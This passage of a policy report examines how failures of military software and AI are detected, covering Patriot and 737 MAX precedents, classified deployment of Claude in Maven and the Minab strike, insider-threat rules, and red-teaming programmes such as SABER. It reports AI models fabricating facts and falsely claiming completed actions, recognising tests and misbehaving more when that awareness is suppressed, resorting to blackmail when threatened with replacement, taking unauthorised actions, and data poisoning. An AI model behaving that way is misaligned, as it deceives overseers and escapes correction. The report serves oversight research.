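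The report came out quickly, but the public version left out important facts. The Navy initially withheld that the Vincennes had been in Iranian waters. Ding counted more than 70 references to the captain in the 153-page report and none to RCA, so other engineers could learn little from it about how the display came to be designed that way.

A similar mistake happened in December 2024, when the cruiser USS Gettysburg, which also uses Aegis, mistook a Navy F/A-18 for a cruise missile and shot it down, according to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. The causes may be quite different after 36 years of upgrades, so this does not show that the Navy ignored the lessons of 1988.

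### The Boeing 737 MAX, 2018–19

Boeing added software called MCAS to the 737 MAX to make it handle like earlier 737s. MCAS pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high relative to the oncoming air. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. On 29 October 2018, a faulty reading caused MCAS to push a Lion Air flight's nose down repeatedly until the aircraft crashed off Indonesia, killing 189 people. An Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed in a similar way on 10 March 2019, killing 157.

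The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had delegated much of the aircraft's certification to Boeing employees. During development, Boeing made MCAS much more powerful, and the officials assessing the aircraft did not fully understand the change. The FAA also agreed to Boeing's request to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. The House transportation committee's 2020 investigation found that in a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation and considered the result catastrophic. Boeing continued to assume that airline pilots would react much faster.

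As at Dhahran, a useful warning did not reach the crew who needed it. On the day before the Lion Air crash, the same aircraft had the same problem, and its pilots regained control by switching off the motor that MCAS was using. They left this out of the maintenance log, so the next crew did not learn what had worked.

Within about ten days of the crash, Boeing and the FAA reminded pilots how to switch off the motor. In December the FAA estimated that, without a correction, the fleet might suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime, but it still allowed the aircraft to fly while Boeing worked on new software. China grounded its fleet the day after the second crash, European regulators followed, and the United States grounded the aircraft from 13 March until November 2020. The revised software compares both sensors and pushes the nose down only once per event.

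Boeing had a commercial interest in avoiding crashes, but it was also competing with Airbus and wanted to spare airlines the cost of retraining pilots. AI developers under pressure to release models have similarly mixed incentives. The FAA delegated certification work to Boeing and so depended on the company for its understanding of the software.

Civil aviation made up for some of this after the crashes. Airliners must carry flight recorders, whereas American commanders could decline to attach recorders to their Patriots. Indonesian investigators, who did not answer to Boeing or the FAA, published a preliminary report within a month. Foreign regulators could ground the aircraft without American agreement. Commercial AI has no equivalent system of compulsory recorders and public investigations, so AI companies would probably learn less from a disaster than the 737 MAX case suggests.

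### How quickly the institutions learned

| Case | Warning beforehand | Response | What the public could read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dhahran | Israeli data, two weeks before | A correction in five days, which took ten more to reach Dhahran | GAO's technical account, within a year |
| Patriots in Iraq | Exercises and operational tests before the war | Firing restricted after the second shootdown, but similar errors in tests about three years later | A British summary after 14 months and an American one after 22, with the full American report classified |
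| Vincennes | An engineer's objection in the mid-1970s | Display changes announced after seven weeks | A redacted report after seven weeks |
| 737 MAX | A simulator session in 2012 | Grounded after the second crash, with corrected software approved about two years after the first | A preliminary report within a month, then full investigations and internal Boeing documents |

Neither the military nor the commercial institutions were consistently faster. The Army wrote its Dhahran correction in days, while Boeing took about two years to write its correction and get it approved. In both the 2003 and the 737 MAX cases, officials imposed a decisive restriction only after a second fatal failure.

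The armed forces can also repair software quickly in a crisis when its developers work closely with users. During the evacuation of Kabul in 2021, the surge in flights overloaded an Air Force planning tool. Kessel Run, the Air Force's own software unit, fixed it within 12 hours with help from its users. Ding contrasts this with the usual practice, in which users try the system only late in development, when changes are expensive. He acknowledges that one success with a planning tool does not show that the same approach would work for weapons.

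The public learned more, and usually sooner, about the commercial failure. Outsiders had little information for most of the first year after the 2003 shootdowns. In February 2004, *Blue On Blue* (Riggs, 2004) presented a Texas television station's own investigation of the F/A-18 shootdown and reported that an Army investigation had kept the circumstances secret until then. Britain published its summary of the Tornado inquiry in May, when the junior defence minister, Caplin (2004), placed it in the House of Commons library. Because the Tornado's crew were British, a second government had its own reason to investigate. If the Patriot had shot down only American aircraft, the public might have learned about the faulty classification rules later.

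This comparison can include only failures that became public, which are an unusual sample. Each of the four killed people in circumstances that a government could not conceal. Hawley mentions anecdotal reports of Patriots nearly firing on friendly aircraft in 1991, but incidents like these rarely get a public inquiry, and neither do faults that testers catch before a system enters service. The four cases therefore can't show what share of faults military or commercial institutions catch, and secrecy makes the military record less complete than the commercial one.

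GAO's *Software Challenges in Mission-Critical DOD Systems* reviewed defence software in the early 1990s and found recurring faults in testing, such as inaccurate models and a failure to test whole systems together. This makes it less likely that Patriot and Aegis were isolated cases. But auditors tend to examine programmes already in trouble, so the review may not be representative of defence software as a whole.

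### What carries over to trained systems

Trained systems will also meet conditions that their testers left out. The Patriot's designers did not expect it to run for 100 hours, and the people who wrote its classification rules did not allow for a sky full of friendly aircraft. An engineer who understood the Patriot's clock could predict that its error would grow with time, but nobody could easily make such a prediction from a neural network's parameters.

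Slow warnings would be just as dangerous. When a developer finds a fault in a commercial model, military users need to know which tasks it affects, how to recognise it and what to do until a new version arrives. A message that the model "may be unreliable in long sessions" would repeat the mistake of 21 February 1991, when Patriot users were warned about "very long run times" but not told how long was too long. Warnings about an adapted commercial model may also have to pass through an extra organisation, going from the developer to the Department's AI office and then to a headquarters that uses the model under another name.

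Over-trust will probably carry over too, though its extent depends on the organisation. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, compares the Army's use of Patriot with the Navy's use of Aegis and concludes that organisations can use the same technology in very different ways. Training and procedures can therefore reduce over-trust, but operators also need an independent way to check the machine. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* argues that the Patriot crews were in no position to question their sensors once the assumptions behind the automation no longer held. An officer who receives a chatbot's summary of 500 intelligence reports may be in much the same position.

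Some advocates conclude that governments should concentrate on design. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) argues that brittleness and opacity are faults of design, not of operators, and that weapons should pass certification before the government awards a contract. There is some support for this in a study of military aviation accidents, cited by Ding, which found that 70 to 90% of decisions relevant to safety came in the early concept stage. But certification did not catch the faults in the 737 MAX, because the certifiers depended on the manufacturer and did not fully understand the aircraft's software. The Dhahran fault appeared after years of service, so weapons certified early would also need continued monitoring.

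The method of repair carries over least well to neural networks. At Dhahran, engineers could find the calculation that lost precision, correct it, and work out how much the correction would help. GAO's auditors checked the result by doing the key calculations themselves. The 737 MAX's engineers could specify that MCAS must compare two sensors. A neural network that has learned the wrong objective has no single line of code to correct, so its developers must usually retrain and retest it. Even with readable code, the Army still saw the same kinds of Patriot errors in tests 14 years after the shootdowns.

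## How classification affects the detection and reporting of failures

Warnings about a faulty system can spread slowly even when nobody is trying to keep them secret. If the system is classified, many of the people who could diagnose or repair it may never see the warning.

US agencies classify information as Confidential, Secret or Top Secret, depending on how badly its release would damage national security. A clearance makes someone eligible to see material up to a given level, but they also need a work-related reason to see it, known as need-to-know. Agencies put especially sensitive material into compartments, each with its own list of approved readers. Classified data sits on networks isolated from the public internet, and staff move files onto them through controlled transfer points. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI models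 now run in the Department's Impact Level 6 and 7 environments, which are for classified work. ChatGPT Mil, at Impact Level 5, handles only unclassified data.

### What changes for the model

Fewer people see what a model on a classified network writes. If it summarises files from a small compartment, perhaps twenty people could notice an error, and they are not allowed to discuss it with a colleague outside the compartment who knows more about AI.

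The developer may lose sight of the model altogether, as Anthropic did with Claude Gov, but OpenAI negotiated a role for its own cleared staff. *Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend* (Barak, 2026) gives an OpenAI researcher's personal view that abuse is much harder to detect in classified settings, but that the company's safety software and on-site engineers make detection possible. Some readers who replied were doubtful. One thought that mass surveillance could look just like ordinary data analysis, and another thought that OpenAI would never hear of attempts to bypass its safeguards if its systems kept no record of prompts. They were discussing misuse by the government, but misalignment raises a similar problem, because a summary that omits an inconvenient document looks like any other summary.

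Updates also take longer to reach users on classified systems. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* quotes Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, as saying that these systems "take a lot of work to integrate on". Until testers approve a new version and staff install it, users keep the old version with its faults, though they also avoid any new ones in the update.

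A failure report that includes the original prompt and answer is generally classified at the same level as the data in them. A user can write an unclassified description instead, but it may leave out the details an engineer needs to reproduce the failure.

### Do more observers find more faults?

A critic of secrecy might reason as follows:

1. People find more faults when many independent observers use and study a system.
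2. Classification removes most of those observers.
3. The cleared people who remain cannot make up the loss.

A fault is more likely to be reported when more people encounter it. If each person has a 1% chance of recognising and reporting it, the chance that at least one of n people does so is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is 18% for 20 people and 99.996% for 1,000. But this assumes that the observers are independent. If the fault is an omission that no reader can see, more readers don't help. Adding observers with different information, tools and interests therefore improves detection more than adding users of the same kind.

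Classified systems can still have many users. The Maven Smart System, the targeting platform that Central Command used in Iran, reportedly had more than 20,000 in May 2025. Its supplier, Palantir, claims that the number doubles every six months, and CSIS infers a user base of roughly 80,000. Classification mainly excludes other observers, such as academics, journalists, rival companies and most of the developer's staff.

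The loss is smaller for an adapted commercial model than for a purpose-built classified system, which has no public version for outsiders to study. If outsiders find that the public version of a commercial model cheats on coding tasks, the Department can read about it and check its own copy. Outsiders learn much less about what the Department finds. They also cannot study what the Department has added, such as fine-tuning on its own data, connections to other tools and access to secret files.

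The Department itself acknowledges that some of the secrecy is unnecessary. *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (Lawrence, 2026) describes an October memo in which the deputy defence secretary, Steve Feinberg, complained that incorrect classifications were "trapping vital data in stovepipes". An Air Force notice from August mentioned high error rates and frequent over-classification. Feinberg's remedy is a trial, to begin within six months, of AI tools that will help to classify information. These tools could also learn the wrong objective. If officials corrected them mostly for classifying too little, the tools might learn to classify too much, and fewer people would then see the reports that revealed the problem.

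It is harder to judge whether the remaining people with clearances can make up for the loss of those without, because classified networks have some advantages. Rules for human insiders require agencies to monitor what users do on these networks, so investigators could have a fuller record than a company that deletes its customers' prompts for privacy. However, someone has to search the records for the right thing, as Anthropic's late discovery of its models' break-ins showed.

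Vetted users are less likely than the public to try to trick a model, so investigators can more easily attribute strange behaviour to the model itself. But vetting people for trustworthiness does not establish whether they can recognise reward hacking.

Confidentiality can also encourage people to admit mistakes. The US Air Force often investigates a serious accident twice, once for public release and once for safety alone. Safety investigators can promise witnesses that their statements won't be used to punish them. A similar promise might persuade an analyst to report that they approved a model's answer without reading it. Investigators can give the witness confidentiality and still share the technical lesson with engineers elsewhere.

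Commercial developers are secretive about their most capable internal models and let outsiders see them only on their own terms. Before release, a commercial model may have no more independent observers than a classified one. After release, however, millions of customers and any interested researcher can try the commercial model and publish what they find.

### Claude and Maven in the Iran campaign

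The United States and Israel began their air campaign against Iran on 28 February 2026, the day after President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. The United States planned its strikes with Maven, a platform that combines data from many sources on one map. At Central Command, it drew on 179 sources in 2024. Computer-vision models label possible targets in images, and users can compare weapons, order a strike and watch the result. Language models let analysts ask questions about the data in ordinary English and look for patterns over time. Until late February 2026, Claude supplied these language capabilities, because Anthropic was the first frontier developer on the classified networks where Maven runs.

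Central Command hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) cites Pentagon data that put the total at 13,000 strikes over 38 days.

Published accounts of Claude's part in this differ. Kane and Chaudhry write that Central Command used Claude through Maven to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026, reprinting Washington Post reporting) says that Maven suggested the targets, provided their coordinates and ranked them, and that pairing it with Claude sped up the campaign. In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (2026), Albergotti writes that Claude quickly scanned and summarised documents. In Channel 4 News' *Inside Anthropic’s battle with the Pentagon*, a source close to Anthropic denied that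 Claude drew up lists of targets. These accounts may partly describe different steps, since a summary can influence which targets a planner chooses without listing any. Nobody has published the prompts or answers that would settle the question.

On the first morning, missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab. Airwars, a group that documents civilian casualties, identified 157 of the dead from public information, 123 of them children (Airwars' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a US strike*). The New York Times (2026) reported a preliminary military finding that the United States was responsible. Officers at Central Command had used outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency to set the coordinates. The school had once been part of the neighbouring naval base, but walls had separated the two for about a decade.

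People with security clearance had noticed the problem. A July letter from Senator Schiff's office (2026) summarises press reports that an analyst had identified the site as a school, but recorded this in a tool that wasn't connected to the main targeting database. Other staff later reviewed the site several times without updating the database. According to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), which cites CNN, the target-development platform also contained alerts that the intelligence needed rechecking, and commanders ignored them for "expediency".

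The warning failed because the databases were poorly linked and because of a decision to hurry. The published accounts don't establish whether classification kept the databases apart, so it's unclear how far secrecy was to blame for that failure. But the school also appeared in public sources, and Albergotti reports that these included Iranian business listings. An outsider who saw the target list could have found the mistake with an internet search. Secrecy prevented that check, but no armed force could publish its target list before a war, so better rules could help only by giving more cleared people the chance to object.

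The role of AI in the mistake is still unclear. In March, Albergotti's sources blamed human analysts, and he suggested that AI might have prevented the error. By September a different account had appeared. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarises a Bloomberg investigation into an unreleased Pentagon review. The review reportedly lists overreliance on AI as one cause, along with flawed intelligence, old satellite images and staffing cuts, so the headline overstates AI's role. Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the site as a target, according to *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (EconoTimes, 2026). These reports are consistent with a person approving the strike, because people can approve a recommendation without checking it properly.

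None of these reports shows that a model was misaligned. If Maven did recommend the school, it may have relied on an outdated record or, as unreliable systems sometimes do, failed to use evidence it had about the school. One could also speculate that it had learned to produce targets that users were likely to accept, which would be misalignment by the commander's standard.

An investigator could test these explanations by rerunning the system on its original inputs, then adding the analyst's note to see whether the recommendation changed. Anthropic did something similar when it gave Mythos 5 altered evidence about its surroundings. At Minab, this would require the exact software versions, inputs and logs, none of which is public. Outsiders cannot establish whether Claude handled any document about the school. They also cannot estimate Maven's error rate, because no one has published how many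 wrong recommendations human reviewers rejected during the campaign.

Most of what the public knows comes from leaks and from outsiders' reconstructions of events. Airwars could identify victims, and weapons experts could recognise a Tomahawk missile in a video, but a model's output leaves no such traces. Leaks can provide some of the missing information, but sources choose what to disclose, and reporters usually cannot check it against the records.

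An investigation began in March, but its results were still unreleased in July, and the military had delayed a related intelligence review (The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*). The results remained unpublished on 23 October. In July, Senator Kaine's office (2026) asked the Department what formal procedures analysts have for reporting concerns about a target, and what happens after they do. Such procedures may well exist, but even a senator apparently could not easily find out how they work.

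### More companies on secret networks

On 1 May 2026 the Department increased the number of frontier AI vendors authorised for its most highly classified networks from one to eight. OpenAI, Google and SpaceX are among the companies with agreements for classified work. Michael had regretted the Department's dependence on a single vendor and promised that this would "never again" happen.

Having several models could help detect failures. Analysts can give two models the same files and investigate where the answers differ, one of the few cross-checks that do not require outsiders. This will not reveal errors that both models share, and models trained on similar data may share many. More companies will also want staff with clearances, so more people who understand the models may be able to observe them in use.

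But each addition gives the Department's testers more to do. Kane and Chaudhry argue that the Department has not expanded its evaluation facilities, workforce or legal capacity to match. If each of the eight vendors released a new model every three months, testers would have to examine 32 models a year, each within 30 days of its public release. In comments republished by the AI Now Institute, Khlaaf argued that the Department had moved faster on its 2025 agreements with frontier developers than proper testing and risk assessment normally allow. She also considers independent checks of a supplier's claims a long-standing requirement for military systems.

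### Secrecy in the testing of commercial models

Commercial models are also becoming subject to government secrecy before they reach the market. An executive order of 2 June called for a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government access to advanced models up to 30 days before release. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft (Axios, *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). On 4 August White House staff went over the finished version with companies but did not plan to publish it (Axios, *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, 2026). It was still unpublished when Conner reviewed it on 13 October (*The Many Open Questions*, 2026).

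The framework covers the review of commercial models, not their military use. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) describes some of its terms, based on accounts from people whom officials had briefed. The government would store models in high-security environments, limit which employees could use them and log their access. Officials from several agencies would take part in the review. The framework excludes open models, whose parameters anyone can download, and does not clearly define the "state-of-the-art" capabilities that bring a model under it.

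Keeping test questions secret makes them harder to train for, as with the hidden data recommended for procurement, and military testers can draw such questions from classified plans and exercises. The executive order also classifies the benchmarking of cyber capabilities, which could help attackers. The government can keep both secret and still disclose what kinds of fault it looks for and whether a model passed.

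Officials also encouraged companies to submit models as close as possible to release. Testing at that stage is useful for measuring the final product's capabilities, but less useful for detecting misalignment, because reviewers will not see how the model acquired its objectives.

The government may also be reducing the number of independent testers. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to let American officials review new models before the British institute sees them. A month earlier, the institute had disclosed unauthorised actions by Claude Mythos 5. A short delay would do little harm if the institute still had time to test before release, but a longer one could leave American reviewers as the only government testers before release, when problems are easiest to fix.

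### Do insider-threat rules cover a model?

Armed forces have long had to detect misbehaviour by people with access to secrets. US guidance from 2012 describes an insider threat as someone's use of authorised access, "wittingly or unwittingly", to harm national security. Pistillo and colleagues argue that an AI model on a classified network can fit this description. It has authorised access, and it could leak information, sabotage work or copy itself elsewhere. Because the definition includes unwitting harm, nobody has to decide whether a model has intentions before applying it.

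Pistillo and colleagues found that most of the rules refer to "a person" or "personnel", so an official could fully comply with them without ever examining a model's behaviour. Monitoring of user accounts would probably record some of what an AI agent did, but the resulting alert might lead investigators to the employee whose account the agent was using.

Pistillo and colleagues repeat Pistillo and Stix's 2025 call for realistic tests of misbehaviour, and add that agencies should monitor models continuously and block harmful actions. Agencies would also define which behaviour disqualifies a model from access, and set out how to contain the model, revoke its permissions and review what happened. This would give the people who run classified networks a reason to look for misalignment and the authority to act on it.

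The memorandum goes too far in calling models "functionally indistinguishable" from human staff. Investigators can copy a model and put it through the same situation a thousand times, which they cannot do with an employee. The threat of prison may deter a person but probably has no comparable effect on a model. Background checks are also hard to apply to models. An investigator can ask about an applicant's debts and foreign contacts, but the closest equivalent for a model is its training history, which the developer holds. A fault can also be present in every copy of a model at once, so an agency that finds one copy leaking files should suspect the others.

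Pistillo and colleagues acknowledge that a model that misbehaves in artificial tests will not necessarily misbehave in service. Human insiders have also evaded these programmes. Robert Hanssen, an FBI official, spied for Moscow on and off for more than twenty years before his arrest in 2001. Extending the rules to AI would close a formal gap, but agencies would still need people who can recognise a misaligned model in the logs.

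### The precedent of nuclear weapon safety

Experts with clearances have criticised secret weapons effectively before. In 1990 the House Armed Services Committee asked three physicists to review the safety of American nuclear weapons. Sidney Drell of Stanford University chaired the panel, which also included John Foster, a former director of the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory, and Charles Townes, who had shared a Nobel Prize for work that led to the laser. They studied classified evidence and published an unclassified report that December.

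The panel reported that three-dimensional modeling of accidents on newer computers had shown a greater risk of unintended nuclear detonation in some warheads than their designers had believed. It was also concerned about the Trident II submarine missile, whose warheads sat around a rocket motor. Both the motor's propellant and the chemical explosive in the warheads could detonate in an accident and scatter plutonium. The panel also worried that a fire might endanger the SRAM-A, a nuclear missile that bombers carried while on alert.

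Defense Secretary Dick Cheney had already ordered the SRAM-A missiles off the alert bombers in June 1990, after the directors of the weapons laboratories raised the danger with Congress and the press reported it. The Trident recommendations had less effect, and the Navy kept the original type of explosive in its W88 warhead.

Clearances alone had not brought about change. Engineers at Sandia, the laboratory responsible for many of the weapons' safety devices, had been pressing for better protection in older weapons since 1974. They knew the weapons well, but the military could treat their advice as one more demand on its budget. The Drell panel answered to a congressional committee with power over that budget. Foster's background made it hard to dismiss the panel as outsiders who did not understand weapons, and the unclassified report let the press and the public follow the argument. The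 timing probably helped too, because with the Cold War ending, taking missiles off alert carried less military risk than it would have ten years earlier.

A similar panel for AI would need access across compartments. At Minab, the note about the school and the targeting database were in different tools, and a reviewer who saw only one would have missed the connection. The panel would also need the developers' training records, which the Department often does not have, and the ability to run its own experiments on the models. Finding members would be difficult because US clearances generally require citizenship, which rules out many AI researchers, and many of the remaining experts work for the companies under review.

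The panel should also report to someone other than the officials responsible for rapid adoption. PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety are reporting* (2026) describes concerns about the independence of the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, CAISSI, after officials there were asked to report informally to a White House office. DOT&E has a stronger legal position, but the defence secretary still cut its staff. Congress could appoint AI reviewers for fixed terms, give them their own budget and require the Department to answer their findings by a deadline.

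Military AI would need a standing panel, because a single review like Drell's would soon be out of date. A military model may have a successor within months, whereas nuclear designs changed slowly. The model's behaviour is also much harder to predict than that of a warhead in a fire, which physicists could calculate.

The members could publish a good deal without disclosing the target list or how the intelligence agencies had gathered their information. After a strike like the one at Minab, they could rerun the targeting software with and without the missing note, then report whether the recommendation changed and whether the fault lay in the data, the model or the human review.

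## Red-teaming under restricted access

A panel that reviews a strike like the one at Minab starts after people have died. Red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a system fail, can find faults earlier, but it mostly finds the kinds of faults the team was looking for.

### Attacks on a system and faults of its own

Some red teams look for ways an enemy could attack a system, while others look for what the system would do wrong if nobody attacked it. A team can do the first job very well and still learn almost nothing about what the system would do wrong on its own.

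Suppose a red team sticks adversarial patches on tanks to fool the gravel recogniser. The recogniser still labels 97 of 100 tanks correctly, compared with 98 without the patches, so the team reports that it resists attack. The report is accurate, but the patches may have had little effect because the recogniser relies mostly on the ground. This fault also makes it call a tank on grass a truck. Testing it with trucks parked on gravel would have exposed the fault at once, but the team would have had to think of the ground as a way to attack.

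Chatbots can have the same problem. CNAS describes a test in which OpenAI ran GPT-5 on conversations typical of real use. The model sometimes knowingly invented facts and citations, or claimed to have done things it had not. None of this required an attacker, so a red team that checked only whether outsiders could extract secrets from the model would have missed it.

Military red-teaming mostly tests AI systems against outside attackers. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025), a call for research proposals, defines an AI red team as experts who "emulate a potential adversary". *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025), a Carnegie Mellon University paper funded by the Department of Defense, treats AI red-teaming as a branch of cybersecurity red-teaming, in which the opponent is an intruder.

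In *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) argue that red-teaming began in the armed forces as an exercise in critical thinking, and that with generative AI it has shrunk to a search for flaws in individual models. They want teams to examine the whole development process and the behaviour that emerges when models, users and surroundings interact. The older approach is better for catching misalignment, because a team free to question everything could ask whether a vehicle recogniser had learned to recognise vehicles at all.

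### The crowdsourced pilots

The CDAO has tried red-teaming with large groups. One exercise, in spring 2024, offered a financial bounty. For a later one, on military medicine, the CDAO used Humane Intelligence, a technology nonprofit. According to OrangeSlices AI's *CDAO Sponsors Crowdsourced AI Assurance Pilot in the Context of Military Medicine*, more than 200 people took part, including clinicians and healthcare analysts. They compared three popular language models on two tasks, summarising clinical notes and giving medical advice as a chatbot, and produced more than 800 findings of potential vulnerabilities and biases.

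This exercise served both purposes. A model can show bias in summarising patients' notes by itself, and clinicians are the right people to notice it. But the total of 800 is weak evidence of how safe the models were, because these were potential problems, several people may have found the same one, and a trivial slip counts as much as a dangerous omission. Calculating an error rate would also require the number of attempts.

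A spokesperson told DefenseScoop (2025) that the programme was meant to bring "a wide variety of perspectives and disciplines" into AI assurance. It is unclear whether the CDAO has run another exercise since. The Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* urges the office to go further, with safety thresholds in procurement, red-teaming before deployment and a shared repository of benchmarks. A staff shortage in the CDAO's Responsible AI Division would make this difficult.

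### SABER

DARPA's SABER programme deals only with attacks on AI systems. According to DARPA, the programme's manager, Nathaniel Bastian, said that no well-developed capability existed for testing fielded AI systems against such attacks. Researchers have shown many attacks in laboratories, where they controlled the images and could often read the model's parameters. An enemy in the field has to get an adversarial patch in front of a moving camera in poor light, so laboratory results may exaggerate the danger.

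SABER has three groups of participants. Companies develop the means of attack, which include printed patches, hacking and electronic interference with sensors. Other research teams supply the vehicles and drones. A government team plans the exercises, carries out the attacks and measures the damage. In SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*, Bastian said that the partners include DOT&E, Cyber Command and the National Security Agency.

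The plan has two nine-month exercises, each with four week-long experiments. In the first, the red team tries to slow down a self-driving ground vehicle on its way to a destination. In the second, it tries to make drones fail at missions such as reconnaissance or strikes. DARPA scores the red team with this formula:

ARTE = 1 / (aP + bT + cC)

P is the system's performance under attack divided by its performance when not under attack. T and C are the time and cost of the attack, scaled between 0 and 1, and a, b and c are weights. A higher score means a more effective red team. DARPA expects the score to rise 40% above its starting level by the end of each exercise.

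A vehicle that averages 20 kilometres per hour normally and 15 under attack has a P of 0.75. Suppose the vehicle has learned to save time in both runs by passing dangerously close to soldiers. P is still 0.75, because the formula compares the system's performance under attack with its own normal performance, and a fault present in both cancels out.

The red team can also reach its target without doing more damage. If the weights are equal and P, T and C all start at 0.5, the score is 2. Cutting T and C to about 0.29 raises the score to 2.8, the full 40% increase, with P unchanged. Cheaper and faster attacks are a real danger in war, but a better score doesn't necessarily mean that the team has found a new weakness.

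One part of SABER might still help with misalignment. The call for proposals gives the example of an attacker who tampers with stored training data so that a model does badly in one environment but well on test ranges. The attacker would be deliberately creating the same fault that the gravel recogniser had. DARPA says it will test poisoned data, but it does not guarantee that the system's developers will train on it. Developers who train on it and notice nothing would probably also miss the fault if it arose by accident. DARPA is not paying for defences, but the red team will share its findings with the developers.

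The programme is now under way. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) reports a $3.9 million contract for BAE Systems, and BidPulsar, a contract-tracking site, lists one of $4.7 million for Lockheed Martin. HigherGov (2026) records 51 bids and dates the BAE contract from 1 February 2026 to 31 January 2028. Kitware (2026), a software company, announced its own two-year, $4 million contract in May.

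Counting from February, the ground-vehicle experiments should fall in June, August and November 2026 and February 2027, and the drone exercise should run from March to November 2027. If DARPA has kept to this schedule, three of the eight experiments are over, but it does not appear to have published any results.

SABER excludes language models because, according to Bastian, industry already red-teams them but neglects the kind of machine learning that steers vehicles and recognises targets. This division of labour is sensible for attacks, but SABER will reveal nothing about how a chatbot or an agent behaves on a military network.

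### The test range and joint exercises

The NSPM-11 memorandum mentions an AI test range and joint red-team exercises with companies but does not firmly require either. Officials had until 3 September to write a computing plan that "should include" the range, and until 3 October to form partnerships with willing companies. Those partnerships "may include" joint exercises.

Crowell & Moring, a law firm, also stresses that the companies must be willing to take part. The partnerships are supposed to secure American models, including against "distillation", in which a rival trains its own model on another model's answers. So these exercises, if they happen, will probably focus on theft and intrusion. The range could be used to test for those or for misalignment, since the memorandum says only that it is for national security uses.

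By early December 2026, the government did not appear to have announced a site or budget for the range, or a first joint exercise under the memorandum, though officials may have met both deadlines without telling the public. The Army was already holding related events. *Army convenes industry leaders for AI tabletop exercise focused on cyber defense* (U.S. Army, 2026) describes one in April, when fourteen senior cybersecurity executives came to the Pentagon to work on the use of AI in cyber defence. Participants in a tabletop exercise talk through a scenario, which can show who would call whom in a crisis but not how a particular model behaves.

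### What each restriction hides

Security clearances limit who can red-team military AI. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) requires at least a Secret clearance for the exercises and bars permanent residents from the classified work. The red-teaming takes place on site, so using a crowd like the medical pilot's is impractical. A small cleared team is likely to miss faults that only an unusual specialist would recognise, such as a model deliberately doing a task slightly worse than it could.

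Some of this loss is avoidable. DARPA expects that teams can do much of their research between exercises without using classified information. NSPM-11 orders a reserve of AI specialists from outside government, and CNAS suggests clearing experts in advance and keeping them on call through existing contracts with AI developers. Specialists without clearances can write tests for a cleared team to run. This works less well for unexpected faults than for those the specialists already have in mind, because they don't see the model's answers and so can't spot a strange one that they would have understood.

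Contracts can restrict when testers work and what they may try. FEMA, for example, found that one of its contracts gave it no right to require tests after the award. A short test before purchase will miss faults that build up slowly, like the false conclusions in the night-watch agent's memory, and faults introduced by later updates. More cleared testers would not help if the contract doesn't give them access to the system. Pistillo and Stix propose that the Department make a full production contract depend on passing misalignment tests during the prototype stage, while it can still choose another supplier.

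Models sometimes reveal an intention to deceive in their chain of thought. CNAS warns that if the government penalises suppliers whenever this happens, they may train their models to stop writing down such intentions, and the misbehaviour could continue undetected. A contract should therefore reward a supplier for disclosing and fixing the cause of the deception, even if that makes its test record look worse than a competitor's.

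Without access to a model's internals, testers can miss behaviour that appears only when the model does not detect that it is being tested. CNAS reports that on some misalignment tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 indicated more than 80% of the time that it might be under test, up from less than 10% for its predecessor. When Anthropic suppressed the internal activity associated with this awareness, the model misbehaved more. A red team that can only type prompts and read answers cannot do this experiment, even if its members have security clearances.

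Open models are a partial substitute, because anyone can examine their parameters. A military team could practise on one and learn which methods work, but it could not assume that a closed model from another company had the same faults. It would be better for the developer's cleared staff to run the internal experiments while the government's team chooses the scenarios. The problem should be smaller for purpose-built systems, since testers are already supposed to obtain the parameters under the Department's testing manual.

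SABER will compare several levels of access, from full knowledge of the system to almost none, to see how much each helps an attacker. Researchers could use the same design to study misalignment by training a model to pursue a wrong objective, giving teams different levels of access to it, and seeing which teams identify the objective. Officials could then judge which kinds of access are worth negotiating for in a contract.

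Commercial testers usually have to invent their military scenarios. In 2025 Anthropic placed leading models in simulated companies and found that the models regularly resorted to blackmail when threatened with replacement. Critics called the scenarios unrealistic, and Anthropic's researchers acknowledged that a model would rarely face so many prompts to misbehave at once. CNAS replies that misbehavior under these conditions is still a failure and weakens any assurance about ordinary conditions.

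Fictional scenarios could miss a fault that depends on military cues, just as the misalignment in Dubiński and colleagues' models depended on cues about coding or fishing. A good scenario can use fictional places and units but copy much of what might matter, including the format of an order, the classification markings and the chain of command. Testers could check it by running a sample of tasks in both the real and the fictional version. If the model behaves the same way in both, researchers without clearance can do most of the remaining work on the fictional one. If it does not, the difference is itself a finding, although the cleared team may have to investigate it alone.

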